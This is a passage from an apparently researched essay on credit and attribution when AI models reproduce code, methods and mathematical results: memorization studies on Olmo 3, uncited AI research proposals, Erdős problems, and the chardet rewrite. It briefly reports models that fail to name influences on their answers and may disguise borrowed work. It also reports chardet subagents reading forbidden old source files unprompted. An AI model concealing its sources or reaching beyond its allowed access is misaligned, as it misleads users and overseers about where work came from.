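The target's answer would be very hard to explain as a guess. The prompt doesn't mention Bulgaria, and even if each of the twelve rates had only ten plausible values, there would be a trillion possible tables.

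Olmo learned the function from CraneCode, a dataset that *Olmo 3* (2025) describes as public Python files rewritten by another language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, following the recipe of Fujii and colleagues. So the wording had probably changed from the original author's at least once before training and changed again in the output, but the rates stayed the same both times.

### How often it happened

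Depending on the model and the programming language, 0.3% to 3.4% of the selected functions met all three conditions, and 0.3% to 1.0% were copied nearly verbatim. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the sample of 10,000 Python functions had 210 cases of functional memorization and 65 of near-verbatim memorization.

A text comparison would have missed over 90% of the functions that the execution tests flagged. But execution tests miss some plain copies. In one example the model reproduced, with a BLEU score of 0.88, a function that fetches book ratings from the Goodreads website, but put a variable name where the original had a secret access key. Without the key the function failed on every input, so its functional similarity was zero. An audit needs both methods to find most of the reuse.

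The larger Olmo 3 model functionally memorized 20% to 70% more functions than the smaller one, so functional memorization increased with model size, as verbatim memorization does.

These rates apply to functions that a filter chose for their specific logic, fewer than a tenth of all functions, and to prompts that contain the code just before the function. Such prompts are closer to what an autocomplete tool receives than to a user's description of a program in plain words. But each model had only one attempt per function, and repeated sampling might well raise the rates.

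Comparison with a reference model removed a large share of the apparent cases of memorization. In C, the larger Olmo 3 model matched the behaviour of 8.1% of the functions that the agents could test. After Meeus and colleagues excluded near-copies and functions that the reference model also matched, no language had more than 3.4% left. The same test without a reference model would give a memorization rate more than twice as high.

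They also counted similar functions in the training data, separating close textual copies from functions with similar meaning but different text. Textual copies strongly predicted near-verbatim memorization. Functional memorization was instead associated with the number of semantically similar functions in all five languages, but the association was modest. In random pairs of one functionally memorized function and one ordinary function, the memorized one had more semantic near-duplicates roughly 63% to 72% of the time. The corresponding range for textual copies and near-verbatim memorization was 87% to 93%.

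Because running code is slow, Meeus and colleagues tested whether a language model could tell if two functions were equivalent by reading them. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 68% of the behavioural matches in the CraneCode sample while wrongly flagging 1% of the other functions. BLEU found 29% at the same false alarm rate. Only about 2% of the functions in that sample were true matches, so out of 10,000 functions the judge would correctly flag about 134 and wrongly flag about 98. About four in ten of its flags would therefore be false. An open model acting as judge found 26% to 41% of the matches in the other five datasets. A judge like this can produce a list for someone to check, but an author would still have to run the code before accusing a developer.

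Finally, the researchers tried to make the model unlearn the 275 memorized Python functions. The most successful method trained it to prefer a replacement function that behaved differently. This reduced memorization without eliminating it, and the model kept over 90% of its usefulness, measured on two sets of coding problems and on agreement with its earlier output. With the methods that brought memorization down to the reference model's level, it kept only 75% to 80%. The researchers also suggest removing semantic duplicates before training. Neither approach credits the author, though either may keep the author's logic out of the output.

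### Memory or better skill

The weak point in the inference is the reference model. The target had a whole further phase of training that the reference did not, which made it better at programming in general. On HumanEval, the larger Olmo 3 target solved 51% of the problems and its reference solved 37%. On MBPP, another set of small Python tasks, they solved 76% and 65%. The target may therefore have got some functions right that the reference missed because of its greater general ability, rather than because it had trained on those functions.

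The published examples differ a good deal in how open they are to this objection.

| Function | What the target reproduced | BLEU | Target's functional similarity | Reference's functional similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission rates (Python) | The rates for three cities | 0.26 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Speeding tickets (Python) | Limits of 60 and 80, each 5 higher on the driver's birthday | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
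| Cinema queue (Java) | Whether a seller of $25 tickets can give everyone change | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Card brands (C) | Which leading digits belong to Visa, MasterCard and American Express | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rate limiter (Go) | An allowance that refills over time and drops by one per request | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0 |

No one could infer the commission rates or the birthday rule from a function's name, but the leading digits of credit cards are public and appear in many places. The rate limiter is a standard technique, and both models used the right field names and measured the elapsed time correctly. The reference model then got the logic backwards, which looks like an ordinary bug. A stronger model would avoid it whether or not it had seen this limiter.

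The same caution applies to *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), which found that control-flow statements such as `if` and `for` were the second most commonly memorized kind of code, at 25.2%, and treated this as a danger to business logic. But most programs are full of such statements, and whether a memorized `if` reveals anything depends on its condition.

The imperfect reference also pushes the count down. Four of the languages, and half of the Python sample, came from a dataset that Olmo 3 had already trained on in its main phase. The reference model had therefore seen those functions too, and the test could detect only the additional effect of seeing them again. It treated anything the reference had already memorized as general knowledge and left it out of the count. It is unclear whether the two errors cancel.

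Even a perfect leave-one-out control could also miss memorized logic that appears in many files. Suppose fifty people have published the same unusual logic, and a model learned it from all of them together. If one file were removed and the model retrained, it would still learn the logic from the other forty-nine. The test would therefore show no memorization from any of the fifty files, although the model could not have produced the logic without them. Meeus and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their reference model missed a whole phase of training, but their result applies to the group of files and doesn't identify which one the model learned from.

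### Many authors, one function

The commission table, for example, has the same cities, brackets and rates as an exercise in SoftUni's *По-сложни проверки* ("More complex conditions"), a set of slides from a Bulgarian programming school's course for beginners. Students compute the commission a firm pays its salespeople, and the sample answer for sales of 499.99 in Plovdiv is 27.50. The speeding rule is also an exercise, *caught_speeding* on CodingBat, a website for practising programming.

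Both functions should have failed the filter, which was supposed to reject coursework. Qwen's rewriting may have helped them pass, since it gave a student's homework the tidy names and formal comments of a company's internal code. This weakens the study's claim that the leak of any function in the sample would be a real violation of somebody's intellectual property, because at least two of the nine published examples of functional memorization implement logic that a teacher assigned to students.

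A credit line for Olmo's commission function could name the student whose Python file ended up in the dataset, although that student's wording had probably disappeared before training. It could also name SoftUni, which set the exercise and publishes the slides under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution. Meeus and colleagues found three more functions in the training data with nearly the same logic in different structures, presumably written by other students. A tool that looked up the closest training file would name one of these people more or less by chance.

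SoftUni seems the best source to credit, because the table is the only distinctive thing in the output and it appears in SoftUni's exercise. But it takes a person or a good search to get from the training file to the slides, and the source isn't always as clear. *Caught Speeding* (2019), a programming contest problem with a named author, has the same limits and birthday exception as the CodingBat exercise. Someone tracing the rule could reasonably take either as its source.

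Similar functions may have one original author whose code others copied and edited. Or several programmers may have written the same solution independently because the problem has one sensible answer, in which case none of them has a stronger claim to credit than the others. The duplicate counts can't distinguish these histories, since they measure only how similar the functions are in meaning and text. The difference matters a lot to an author, and the evidence for it is in dates and commit histories, not in the model.

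Credit is therefore hardest to assign for functions with many look-alikes, which are the most likely to be functionally memorized. The loss is also divided among many people. Each of several hundred students who solved the same exercise has lost very little, unlike the author of a project that a model reproduces at 98% containment, who has lost something identifiable.

### The comparison with a human learner

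Some people will say that this is not a loss of credit, because programmers learn the same way. They read thousands of functions over a career, forget the wording and keep the logic, and nobody expects them to credit the source of every loop they write. On this view, a model that reproduces what a function does in different code has learned as a good student would, rather than copied. The results of Meeus and colleagues offer some support. The models were more likely to reproduce logic that occurred many times, as people remember what they meet repeatedly. The same training also made the larger Olmo 3 better at problems unrelated to the memorized functions. In every setting, at least 96% of the selected functions did not meet the conditions.

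Knowing how to write a commission function is a skill that transfers to any city and any set of rates, but the fact that Varna pays 7.5% between 500 and 1,000 is part of somebody's work. A programmer who received only the one-line signature from a colleague would ask what the rates were. One who happened to fill in SoftUni's table would probably remember the course and could say so if asked, and custom among programmers would favour a comment giving the source of the numbers. The comparison with people therefore supports credit in this case. People also forget their sources and mistake other people's ideas for their own, but a person who does so affects a few projects, whereas every user of a model gets the same unattributed table.

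Neither side is right about every case. The comparison with a student seems fair for the rate limiter, where the model learned a common technique that requires no notice. It fails for the commission rates, where the output depends on someone's choices, which no amount of skill would recover. Sorting the 210 Python functions by hand into these two groups would take a few days and give a much better estimate of how many authors have lost credit than the 0.3% to 3.4% range does.

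## Algorithms and ideas taken from publications

Programmers get many of their methods from research papers. Researchers describe a new algorithm in words, formulas and pseudocode, and many also publish a repository with a working version. A language model trained on these can suggest the algorithm to someone who has never heard of the paper. The model's code may share no text with the repository and contain none of its telltale choices. The repository's licence doesn't cover the method itself, so the author's loss is the citation that scholarly custom requires.

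Citations are the main way to credit ideas. Readers use them to check an idea at its source, and universities and funders count them when deciding on jobs and grants. In *AI Didn’t Steal the Mathematician’s Work, Sam Altman Did*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that openness in science has depended on the norm that scientists credit their peers.

### How a method loses its paper

In 2023, Lin, Trivedi and Sun published a way to tell when a language model is unsure of an answer. They ask the model the same question several times, compare the answers in pairs and put the similarities in a table, the weighted adjacency matrix of a graph. From the table they compute how much the answers disagree. A programmer who asks a coding assistant how to detect when a chatbot is guessing could well receive the same steps in new code with new names, and the assistant can provide them without naming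 the paper.

Famous methods are less likely to lose attribution. A model that suggests Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm by name also credits its inventor. A method that only a few dozen people have cited lacks this protection, especially when developers strip bibliographies from papers before training, as Lozhkov and colleagues did.

A user who asks a model whether an idea is new may not get a reliable answer either. According to Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, models seldom claim a discovery outright, but report that a search found nothing, and the user then announces the result as new.

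Someone who knows the field has to recognize an idea taken from a publication, because the tests in the previous two sections are little help. A research proposal contains no code to run, and text comparison misses paraphrases.

### Experts search for the sources

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked thirteen experts in natural language processing to presume that AI-written research proposals were plagiarized and to look for the sources. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts had rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones.

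The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the code from the earlier study, on twelve topics that the experts knew well. The other 14 were published showcase examples: four proposals from Si and colleagues and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist. Experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then e-mailed the researchers who wrote the source papers and adjusted the scores based on their replies.

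Source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for twelve of the 50 documents (24%), none of which acknowledged its source. For another six, the source authors could not be reached, and including these raises the share to 36%. Judging by the published scores, the experts first flagged 24 documents, and the source authors who replied lowered six of them to 3 or 2. If the remaining six were confirmed at the same rate, the total would be about 16 of 50, or 32%.

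The sample is small, and the experts' instructions may have pushed the scores up. In four cases the source author lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. A more serious gap is that the study included no human-written proposals for comparison. People also reinvent or borrow methods without citing them, and it is unknown how many of their proposals would score 4 or 5 if read with the same suspicion.

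*IdeaTaste* (2026) makes such a comparison automatically. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash overlapped less with the literature up to 2025 than human papers from 2026 did, and the human papers restated an earlier approach or research plan many times more often. The researchers caution that this does not make the proposals more original, because many human papers continue the same group's earlier work. Groups normally cite their own earlier work. An automatic comparison also depends on finding the right earlier paper, and Gupta and Pruthi found that software was bad at this.

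Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether software could detect the plagiarism. When shown a proposal and its source side by side, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognized the match 89% of the time. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine first, the rates fell to 51% for Claude and 69% for GPT-4o. From memory alone, Claude identified the source 1% of the time and GPT-4o 33%, probably because GPT-4o had written the disguised versions. OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals they were given. The test contained only plagiarized proposals, so it didn't measure how often the software would wrongly flag original work.

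One showcased proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matches the method of Lin, Trivedi and Sun step by step, as the original authors confirmed. Its "resonance graph" is their weighted adjacency matrix. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. A simpler explanation is that the system had to produce novel proposals, and these usually introduce new terms.

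The generating system also fetched related papers before it wrote anything, so some of the borrowed methods may have come from papers in the prompt rather than from training. In those cases, the system left out the paper's title even though it was in the prompt.

### Whether newer models name what they used

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and the closest 2026 studies ask slightly different questions. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, gave models the titles and abstracts of eight recent papers and asked for a research idea. They then removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed for the same text:

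A = (1/T) · Σⱼ JS(πⱼ, πⱼ⁻ᵏ)

Here πⱼ is the model's probabilities for token *j* with all eight papers in the prompt, and πⱼ⁻ᵏ is its probabilities without paper *k*. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and T is the number of tokens in the part of the idea under study.

The researchers scored the motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan of each idea. In 79% of ideas, one or two papers scored highest across all four. In one example, a single paper accounted for 70% of the measured influence on the core idea and 85% on the approach. A human author who relied that heavily on one paper would have to cite it.

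The scores partly reflect the order of the papers, since the first one in the prompt received 22% to 35% of the total even after shuffling. But Wang and colleagues found that the scores broadly agreed with the sources the models reported. This suggests that a model can often name a source in its prompt when asked.

Language models are less reliable about what shaped an answer when nobody has asked them for sources. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) covers cases in which a suggestion in the prompt demonstrably influenced a model's answer. Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the answer to the suggestion in 10% of these cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 55%. But GPT-5.5 also credited the suggestion in 23% of cases where it had made no difference. Most of the cases involved factual questions rather than research ideas. Still, if models often omit an influence that is visible in the prompt, their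 failure to mention a paper from their training data is no evidence that they didn't use it.

### Mathematical results matched to earlier papers

Mathematics has the best public record of AI results that later turned out to have a source. Much of it concerns the thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The British mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than a thousand of them on a website and marks each as solved or open, where "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

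| AI system and result | Earlier work | Did the system name it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ten Erdős problems | Published solutions to all ten | Yes |
| Aletheia, Erdős problem 333 | A 1977 paper by Erdős and Newman | Yes, in its last line |
| GPT-5.2, Erdős problem 333 | The same 1977 paper | No |
| Aletheia, Erdős problem 1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai | No, but it cited the 1983 sequel |
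| Aletheia, Erdős problem 397 | A 2012 contest problem | No |
| Astra, sphere packing | A 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator | No |

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems, still listed as open on Bloom's site, for which GPT-5 located published solutions. The misattribution came from OpenAI's Kevin Weil, who, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems.

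Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 to produce a proof for Erdős Problem 333. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Barreto posted it early on Christmas morning 2025 as probably the first solution to an Erdős problem that a language model had found on its own. Within hours, another user pointed to the 1977 paper by Erdős and Newman that already answered the question. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on Gemini, had found that paper earlier in December. Its answer went through the paper's argument without mentioning Erdős and Newman and gave the reference only at the end. Erdős himself seems to have overlooked the connection, since he posed the question after publishing the theorem that answers it.

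In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran the Aletheia agent on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, of which 13 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant. For five of these, Aletheia identified a published solution. For another four, it produced its own solution, but people later found an earlier one. Only four appeared to be new, down from nine before the team finished searching the literature and consulting outside experts. The team spent longer on establishing what was already known and what Erdős had meant than on any other step. They warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces knowledge from its training without acknowledgment.

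They consider problem 1089 a very likely example. The reasoning log shows that Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but the paper's sequel is mentioned many times in the log.

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results by Astra, a model it had not yet released. The original announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), described the problems as having "seen no progress on the main result" for at least ten years. The sharpest dispute was over the sphere-packing result, which improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space with a thousand or more dimensions. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but presents it as new. Miller accused OpenAI of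 research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. It also corrected the announcement.

In another of the ten results, a milder case, Astra constructed a group, a basic object of algebra, that simpler groups cannot approximate in a certain way. The key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told the magazine that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity for ignoring them. Most people saw only the announcement, not the citations in the paper.

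OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that Astra generated the arguments and that people prepared the manuscripts with its help. The company argues that nobody should claim human authorship of an AI proof. It takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness but doesn't mention crediting the work they build on. Feng and colleagues count correct attribution among an author's duties, which they think only people can bear. Sixteen mathematicians take a similar view in the Leiden Declaration, which calls on researchers to disclose their use of AI and credit earlier work, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports.

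In October, there was a similar complaint about examples of elliptic curves that Claude had found. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, who regretted that someone else had to reverse-engineer the examples before people learned that the examples relied on work by Elkies and Klagsbrun.

### Why the source is hard to establish

Finding an earlier paper with the same result does not prove that the model took it from there. Erdős problem 397 concerns the numbers C(2m, m), which count the ways to choose half of 2m objects. Erdős and a co-author asked whether only finitely many products of different numbers of this kind are equal. Aletheia found an endless family of equal products, which begins with

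C(6, 3) · C(8, 4) · C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) · C(12, 6) · C(98, 49)

Both sides equal 5,544 times C(98, 49). GPT-5.2 Pro, working with another AI system, later found the same family, and people then noticed that a 2012 selection test for the Chinese mathematical olympiad team contains essentially the same problem. All the models may have seen the problem in training, or they may have worked out the formula themselves. Unlike the commission rates of Varna, the formula can be derived in a few lines of algebra, and one contributor to an online forum had called the contest problem "too easy". The agreement between two companies' models doesn't settle the question, because they could agree either by finding a natural answer or by learning from the same source.

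Mossel treats an output as evidence of plagiarism if the training data contains a near-duplicate, and as evidence of reasoning if it doesn't. Problem 397 shows that this test is too simple, because a model may have read the answer to a problem that is easy enough for it to solve on its own.

Other results draw on several earlier works. When Barreto and Price got a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, a forum member with a good record of finding forgotten papers searched for an earlier solution and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that nobody can ever rule one out. Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work and seems to draw on that of the number theorist Carl Pomerance. Pomerance didn't solve the problem, but a careful human author who used his ideas would cite him.

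Two independent results can also look like copies of each other when both build on the same earlier work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that smooth fluid motion under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth external force acts on it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that the company had learned of his unpublished progress with Levent Alpöge and adopted their method. As Scientific American reported, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this, although the full solution did follow a similar method. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge had built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa. That research could have led OpenAI's agents to a similar method without any leak. Outsiders can't decide between the two accounts, because the evidence is in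 private conversations and unpublished drafts.

The best overall count comes from a wiki that the mathematician Terence Tao set up to track AI work on Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallies its entries up to June 30, 2026. On 57 problems, AI had produced results without significant human help and nobody had found comparable literature. On another 24, people found comparable literature afterwards. So about 30% of the results that first looked new had a precedent, and that share can only rise as people find more old papers. The figure includes precedents that the model never used, and in at least one case (problem 281) the AI's proof differed from the published one. The figure is therefore better evidence of how often people announce old results as new than of how often models copy them.

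Seeing the training data would help answer the question, but Mossel notes that no major commercial developer publishes it. Even people with inside access may be unable to tell. Feng and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, read Aletheia's logs to check that it had not fetched the earlier solutions, but write that they could not have detected a leak from training. Mossel proposes that anyone who credits a discovery to AI should release the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model and the full transcript. OpenAI published an account of Astra's thinking for each of the ten results, but a model wrote it, and such an account can omit an influence just as an answer can.

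People searching a dataset for the source of an idea would need to search by meaning, since the source may use different terms or be in another language. A match would show only that the model could have learned the idea from that source. Proving that it did would require a reference model trained without the source. For code, Meeus and colleagues could only approximate such a model.

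## Rewriting a named project with a coding agent

In most of the cases so far, a model drew on somebody's work without anyone choosing it. But people also point a coding agent at a particular project and have it build a new version. They know whose work they are replacing, so if the original author's name is missing, somebody decided to leave it out.

### What the person gives the agent

The agent can work from the project's interface (the names, inputs and outputs of its functions), documentation, tests or source code. Tests are especially useful because they run the software on fixed inputs and compare the results with the correct ones, so the agent can check its own work without a person reading every line.

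In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner, an engineering manager at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes spending a couple of hours agreeing on a plan with Claude and then setting one small task at a time. One task included `usePathname`, a function that returns the path of the current page, such as `/shop/shoes`. The agent wrote the code and tests, then ran the test suite. If anything failed, the agent got the error messages and tried again until everything passed and the code went into the project. Faulkner needed about 800 sessions, which cost roughly $1,100 and took less than a week.

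### How chardet changed its licence

chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. Computers store text as numbers, and the same numbers can mean different characters. The two bytes C4 E3 are the Chinese character 你 in the encoding GB2312 and the letters Äã in Latin-1, and they are invalid in UTF-8.

Mark Pilgrim published chardet in 2006. He had translated it into Python from a detector that Mozilla wrote in C++, and it inherited the LGPL from Mozilla's code. Pilgrim withdrew from the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained the library in his spare time since 2012. People now download it more than 130 million times a month.

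Blanchard wanted chardet to join Python's standard library, which comes with every installation, but the LGPL prevented this in 2015. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes him writing in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could. The old design was also becoming hard to improve. According to Blanchard, version 6.0, released in February 2026, was much more accurate than version 5.2 but processed only 11 files a second, down from 55.

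He typed his requirements for a replacement on his phone. It should keep the name chardet and the same public interface, be fast and accurate, and contain nothing based on GPL or LGPL code. He turned the list into a design document and had Claude write the program in an empty repository, telling it not to use LGPL or GPL source or look at the existing chardet code. He reviewed and tested the results. The job took five days with Claude, and he estimated that it would have taken him months alone.

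Version 7.0.0 of chardet came out on March 2, 2026, under the MIT licence. The project's *Changelog* (2026) describes it as a "drop-in replacement" for earlier versions that is 41 times faster than version 6.0.

Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and opened an issue on the project's GitHub page titled "No right to relicense this project". Willison (2026) quotes both sides in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. Pilgrim wrote that anyone who modifies LGPL code has to release the result under the LGPL. He argued that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference, because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original, and that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

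Blanchard conceded exposure to the old code but replied that the test is whether the new code is independent of it, which he said he could measure directly. JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and layout, measured at most 1.29% similarity between version 7.0.0 and the previous release. Similarity between other releases was mostly 80% to 93%.

### What Claude saw of the old code

In his reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard wrote that he had started "in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree". But Willison found in the published plan that Claude had looked at `metadata/charsets.py`, an old file that lists encodings and their properties. Blanchard then went through the transcripts and published a log of every exposure to the old code that he found, which included more than that one file.

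On the first day, a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job) tried twice to list the old project's files, and Blanchard blocked it. But he told Claude to fetch `charsets.py` so that the new version would sort encodings into the same groups. He also had Claude consult two other old files while preparing data for the new detector's statistics. Later, Claude looked up the old function signatures for a speed comparison.

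The largest exposure came on February 27, when subagents, on their own initiative, read two old files in full to check how some old parameters behaved. The files were `__init__.py`, which holds the main public functions, and the 567-line `universaldetector.py`, which coordinates the old detectors. Claude had already written the new detection engine, so this reading can only have affected the parts that keep old programs compatible.

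According to his own log, Blanchard asked for three of the old source files that the subagents read, although his summary gives the impression that they read old source against his instructions. He had also written most of what Claude read, with 510 of the 567 lines attributed to him in Git and 32 to Pilgrim. Claude never opened the files that do the detecting, many of which go back to Mozilla's design.

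Claude could already describe much of those files, however. Willison thought it very likely that the model had trained on chardet, and Blanchard checked by having Claude describe the old architecture from memory. It explained in detail how the old code steps through tables of states to test whether bytes are valid in a given encoding, but it got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several detectors and made up names for states that are only numbers in the source.

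Blanchard concludes that a model cannot reliably reconstruct exact code from training. He appears to have used Claude Opus 4.6, which copied little in the tests by Ding and colleagues, so his conclusion is reasonable for that model. It would be much less safe for the later Opus 4.8.

It is harder to rule out that the model reproduced the original's logic in different code. Meeus and colleagues look for behaviour that a model would not produce without having trained on the original. Their test helps little here, because Blanchard asked for the same interface and accurate answers, which any good model would try to provide whether or not it had trained on the original.

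### Whether it was a clean room

In a clean-room reimplementation, people who have not seen a program's source code rewrite the program from a description alone. Willison's example is Compaq's 1982 clone of the IBM BIOS, the built-in program that starts a PC. One team studied IBM's program and wrote a specification, and a second team wrote a new program from it. If the second team has never seen the original, any resemblance must come from the specification or from chance.

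| Condition | Blanchard's account | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Different people write the specification and the code | Partly met, since he wrote the specification and Claude the code | He reviewed and revised every part of the code |
| The programmers have never seen the original | Not met, since Claude trained on chardet | He had also maintained the old code for over a decade |
| The original stays out of reach during the work | Partly met, with an empty repository and explicit instructions | Claude read several old files, two of them in full and unprompted |

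Both sides therefore agree that there was no true clean room, and Blanchard calls his process an approximation. Pilgrim thinks exposure to the old code is enough to make the new code a modified version. Blanchard, however, sees a clean room as one way of making sure that the result is independent, and thinks comparing the finished code can do the same.

Willison recalls another commenter pointing out an odd consequence of Pilgrim's rule, which is that it would stop Blanchard from ever writing a new encoding detector because he had volunteered to maintain an old one. Meeker, an open-source lawyer, adds in *The Chardet Controversy* that no developer can be completely insulated from public code. Meeker thinks an AI can help by acting as a neutral party between the person who knows the original and the new code. But a model is not very convincing in that role if it can reproduce much of the old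 design from memory.

### What a similarity score can miss

Blanchard's later, more detailed JPlag run gave a maximum similarity (the share of the shorter program that matches) of 1.30% and an average of 0.04%. JPlag compares programs as sequences of tokens, which are coarse units such as an assignment or a function call. It found three matches totaling 47 tokens, out of roughly 3,600 in the new version. The matches were import lines, standard code for a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that happened to have the same pattern as some variable settings.

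The average measures the matches against the combined length of both programs, so the roughly 293,000 lines of version 6.0, most of them generated tables, lower it. Versions 5.2 and 6.0 have an average similarity of only 3.3%, although the detection code carried over unchanged and their maximum similarity is 80%. The 0.04% average therefore adds nothing, and the 1.3% maximum is the figure to use.

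A second tool, Copydetect, found an overlap that JPlag missed, in a table that replaces old encoding names with modern equivalents. Blanchard argues that anyone would arrive at the same table from the Unicode standard. But the table seems to have come from `universaldetector.py`, since his log shows that the subagents extracted a table of this kind from that file. According to the changelog, Blanchard added that feature in 2022, so the reused work seems to be his own.

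Corbet raises a more basic objection to scores of this kind. If Claude had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the similarity would have been low, but most people would still say that the new code derives from the old. Agents can already translate large programs between languages. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) reports that in October 2026, agents run by the developer Theo Browne translated the TypeScript compiler's Go code into Rust. The Rust version passes almost every conformance test.

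chardet's own history is a good example of the translation test. Pilgrim's Python version must have looked very different from Mozilla's C++, but he and his successors treated it as bound by the licence of the code it came from. Blanchard gave exactly this reason in 2021 for being unable to change the licence. A low similarity score would not have freed the 2006 version, so it can't be enough to free the 2026 one.

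A translation keeps the original's parts and how they work together. In the old chardet, dozens of detectors ran in parallel, each keeping a confidence score, and the program picked the answer with the highest score. The new version runs twelve stages in sequence, each of which either settles the answer or narrows the list of candidates. To check whether the bytes C4 E3 are valid GB2312, the old code stepped through a hand-written table one byte at a time. The new code calls Python's own decoder and drops GB2312 if decoding fails.

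By Blanchard's description, chardet 7 is a different program that does the same job. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but both versions are public and anyone can check. He also points out that independent detectors from Google and Firefox filter candidates and score the ones that remain in much the same way, so the general approach isn't unique to the old chardet.

Later in March, Richard Fontana, a co-author of the third version of the LGPL, said he saw no basis for concluding that version 7.0.0 had to be under the LGPL, because nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any copyrightable material that survived from earlier versions or offered another workable theory of a violation. He added that he probably wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself, even for a rewrite without AI. Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right about the copyright. Fontana's argument depends on what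 people have found so far, so a single surviving passage of somebody else's code could change his conclusion.

### The name, and what happened afterwards

Corbet suggests that the same code would have caused much less fuss if Blanchard had published it as a new module called, say, "detectchar". ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* also treats the name as the mistake, rather than the rewrite or the use of AI. Blanchard called the code independent of chardet but released it as the next version of chardet.

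Blanchard accepts that a new name would have avoided most of the controversy. He kept the old one so that existing users would get the faster version with their next update. Meeker suggests that Blanchard may effectively control the name anyway after so many years of maintaining the project.

Keeping the old name may even be better for Pilgrim's credit. The chardet changelog still lists him as the author of the first release in 2006 and describes it as a port of Mozilla's detector. If the rewrite had been released under a new name such as "detectchar", its users would have had no reason to look up Pilgrim or Mozilla's detector.

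People who pass on chardet 6 have to keep its notices. On March 24, Blanchard moved all the 7.x versions from MIT to 0BSD, a licence that doesn't require attribution, to sidestep the question of whether anyone owns the copyright in AI-written code. People who copy chardet 7 therefore don't have to credit Pilgrim, the other contributors or even Blanchard.

Some of the projects that depend on chardet have held off adopting the rewrite. Chardet's packager for Fedora, a Linux distribution, wrote on a Fedora mailing list that he could stay on version 6.0.0 "for quite a while". On April 22, Alexander Kanavin noted that neither Fedora nor Debian, another large distribution, had adopted the rewrite. He was commenting on Wang (2026), *python3-chardet*, which proposed upgrading chardet in Yocto, a toolkit for building Linux systems for devices. In July, Yocto's reviewers marked a second proposal, Anavi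 (2026), *python3-chardet*, as rejected, though the licence dispute may not have been the reason.

*Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade* (Feldroy, 2026) describes a maintainer's side of the problem. Feldroy ran into the dispute while trying to update binaryornot, a small Python library, then removed chardet from it and wrote a new classifier.

Blanchard has continued to develop the new version. NewReleases' *pypi chardet 7.6.0* describes an August update with retrained language statistics. According to Bleasel, no court had ruled on the case as of the end of October.

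### The rebuild of Next.js

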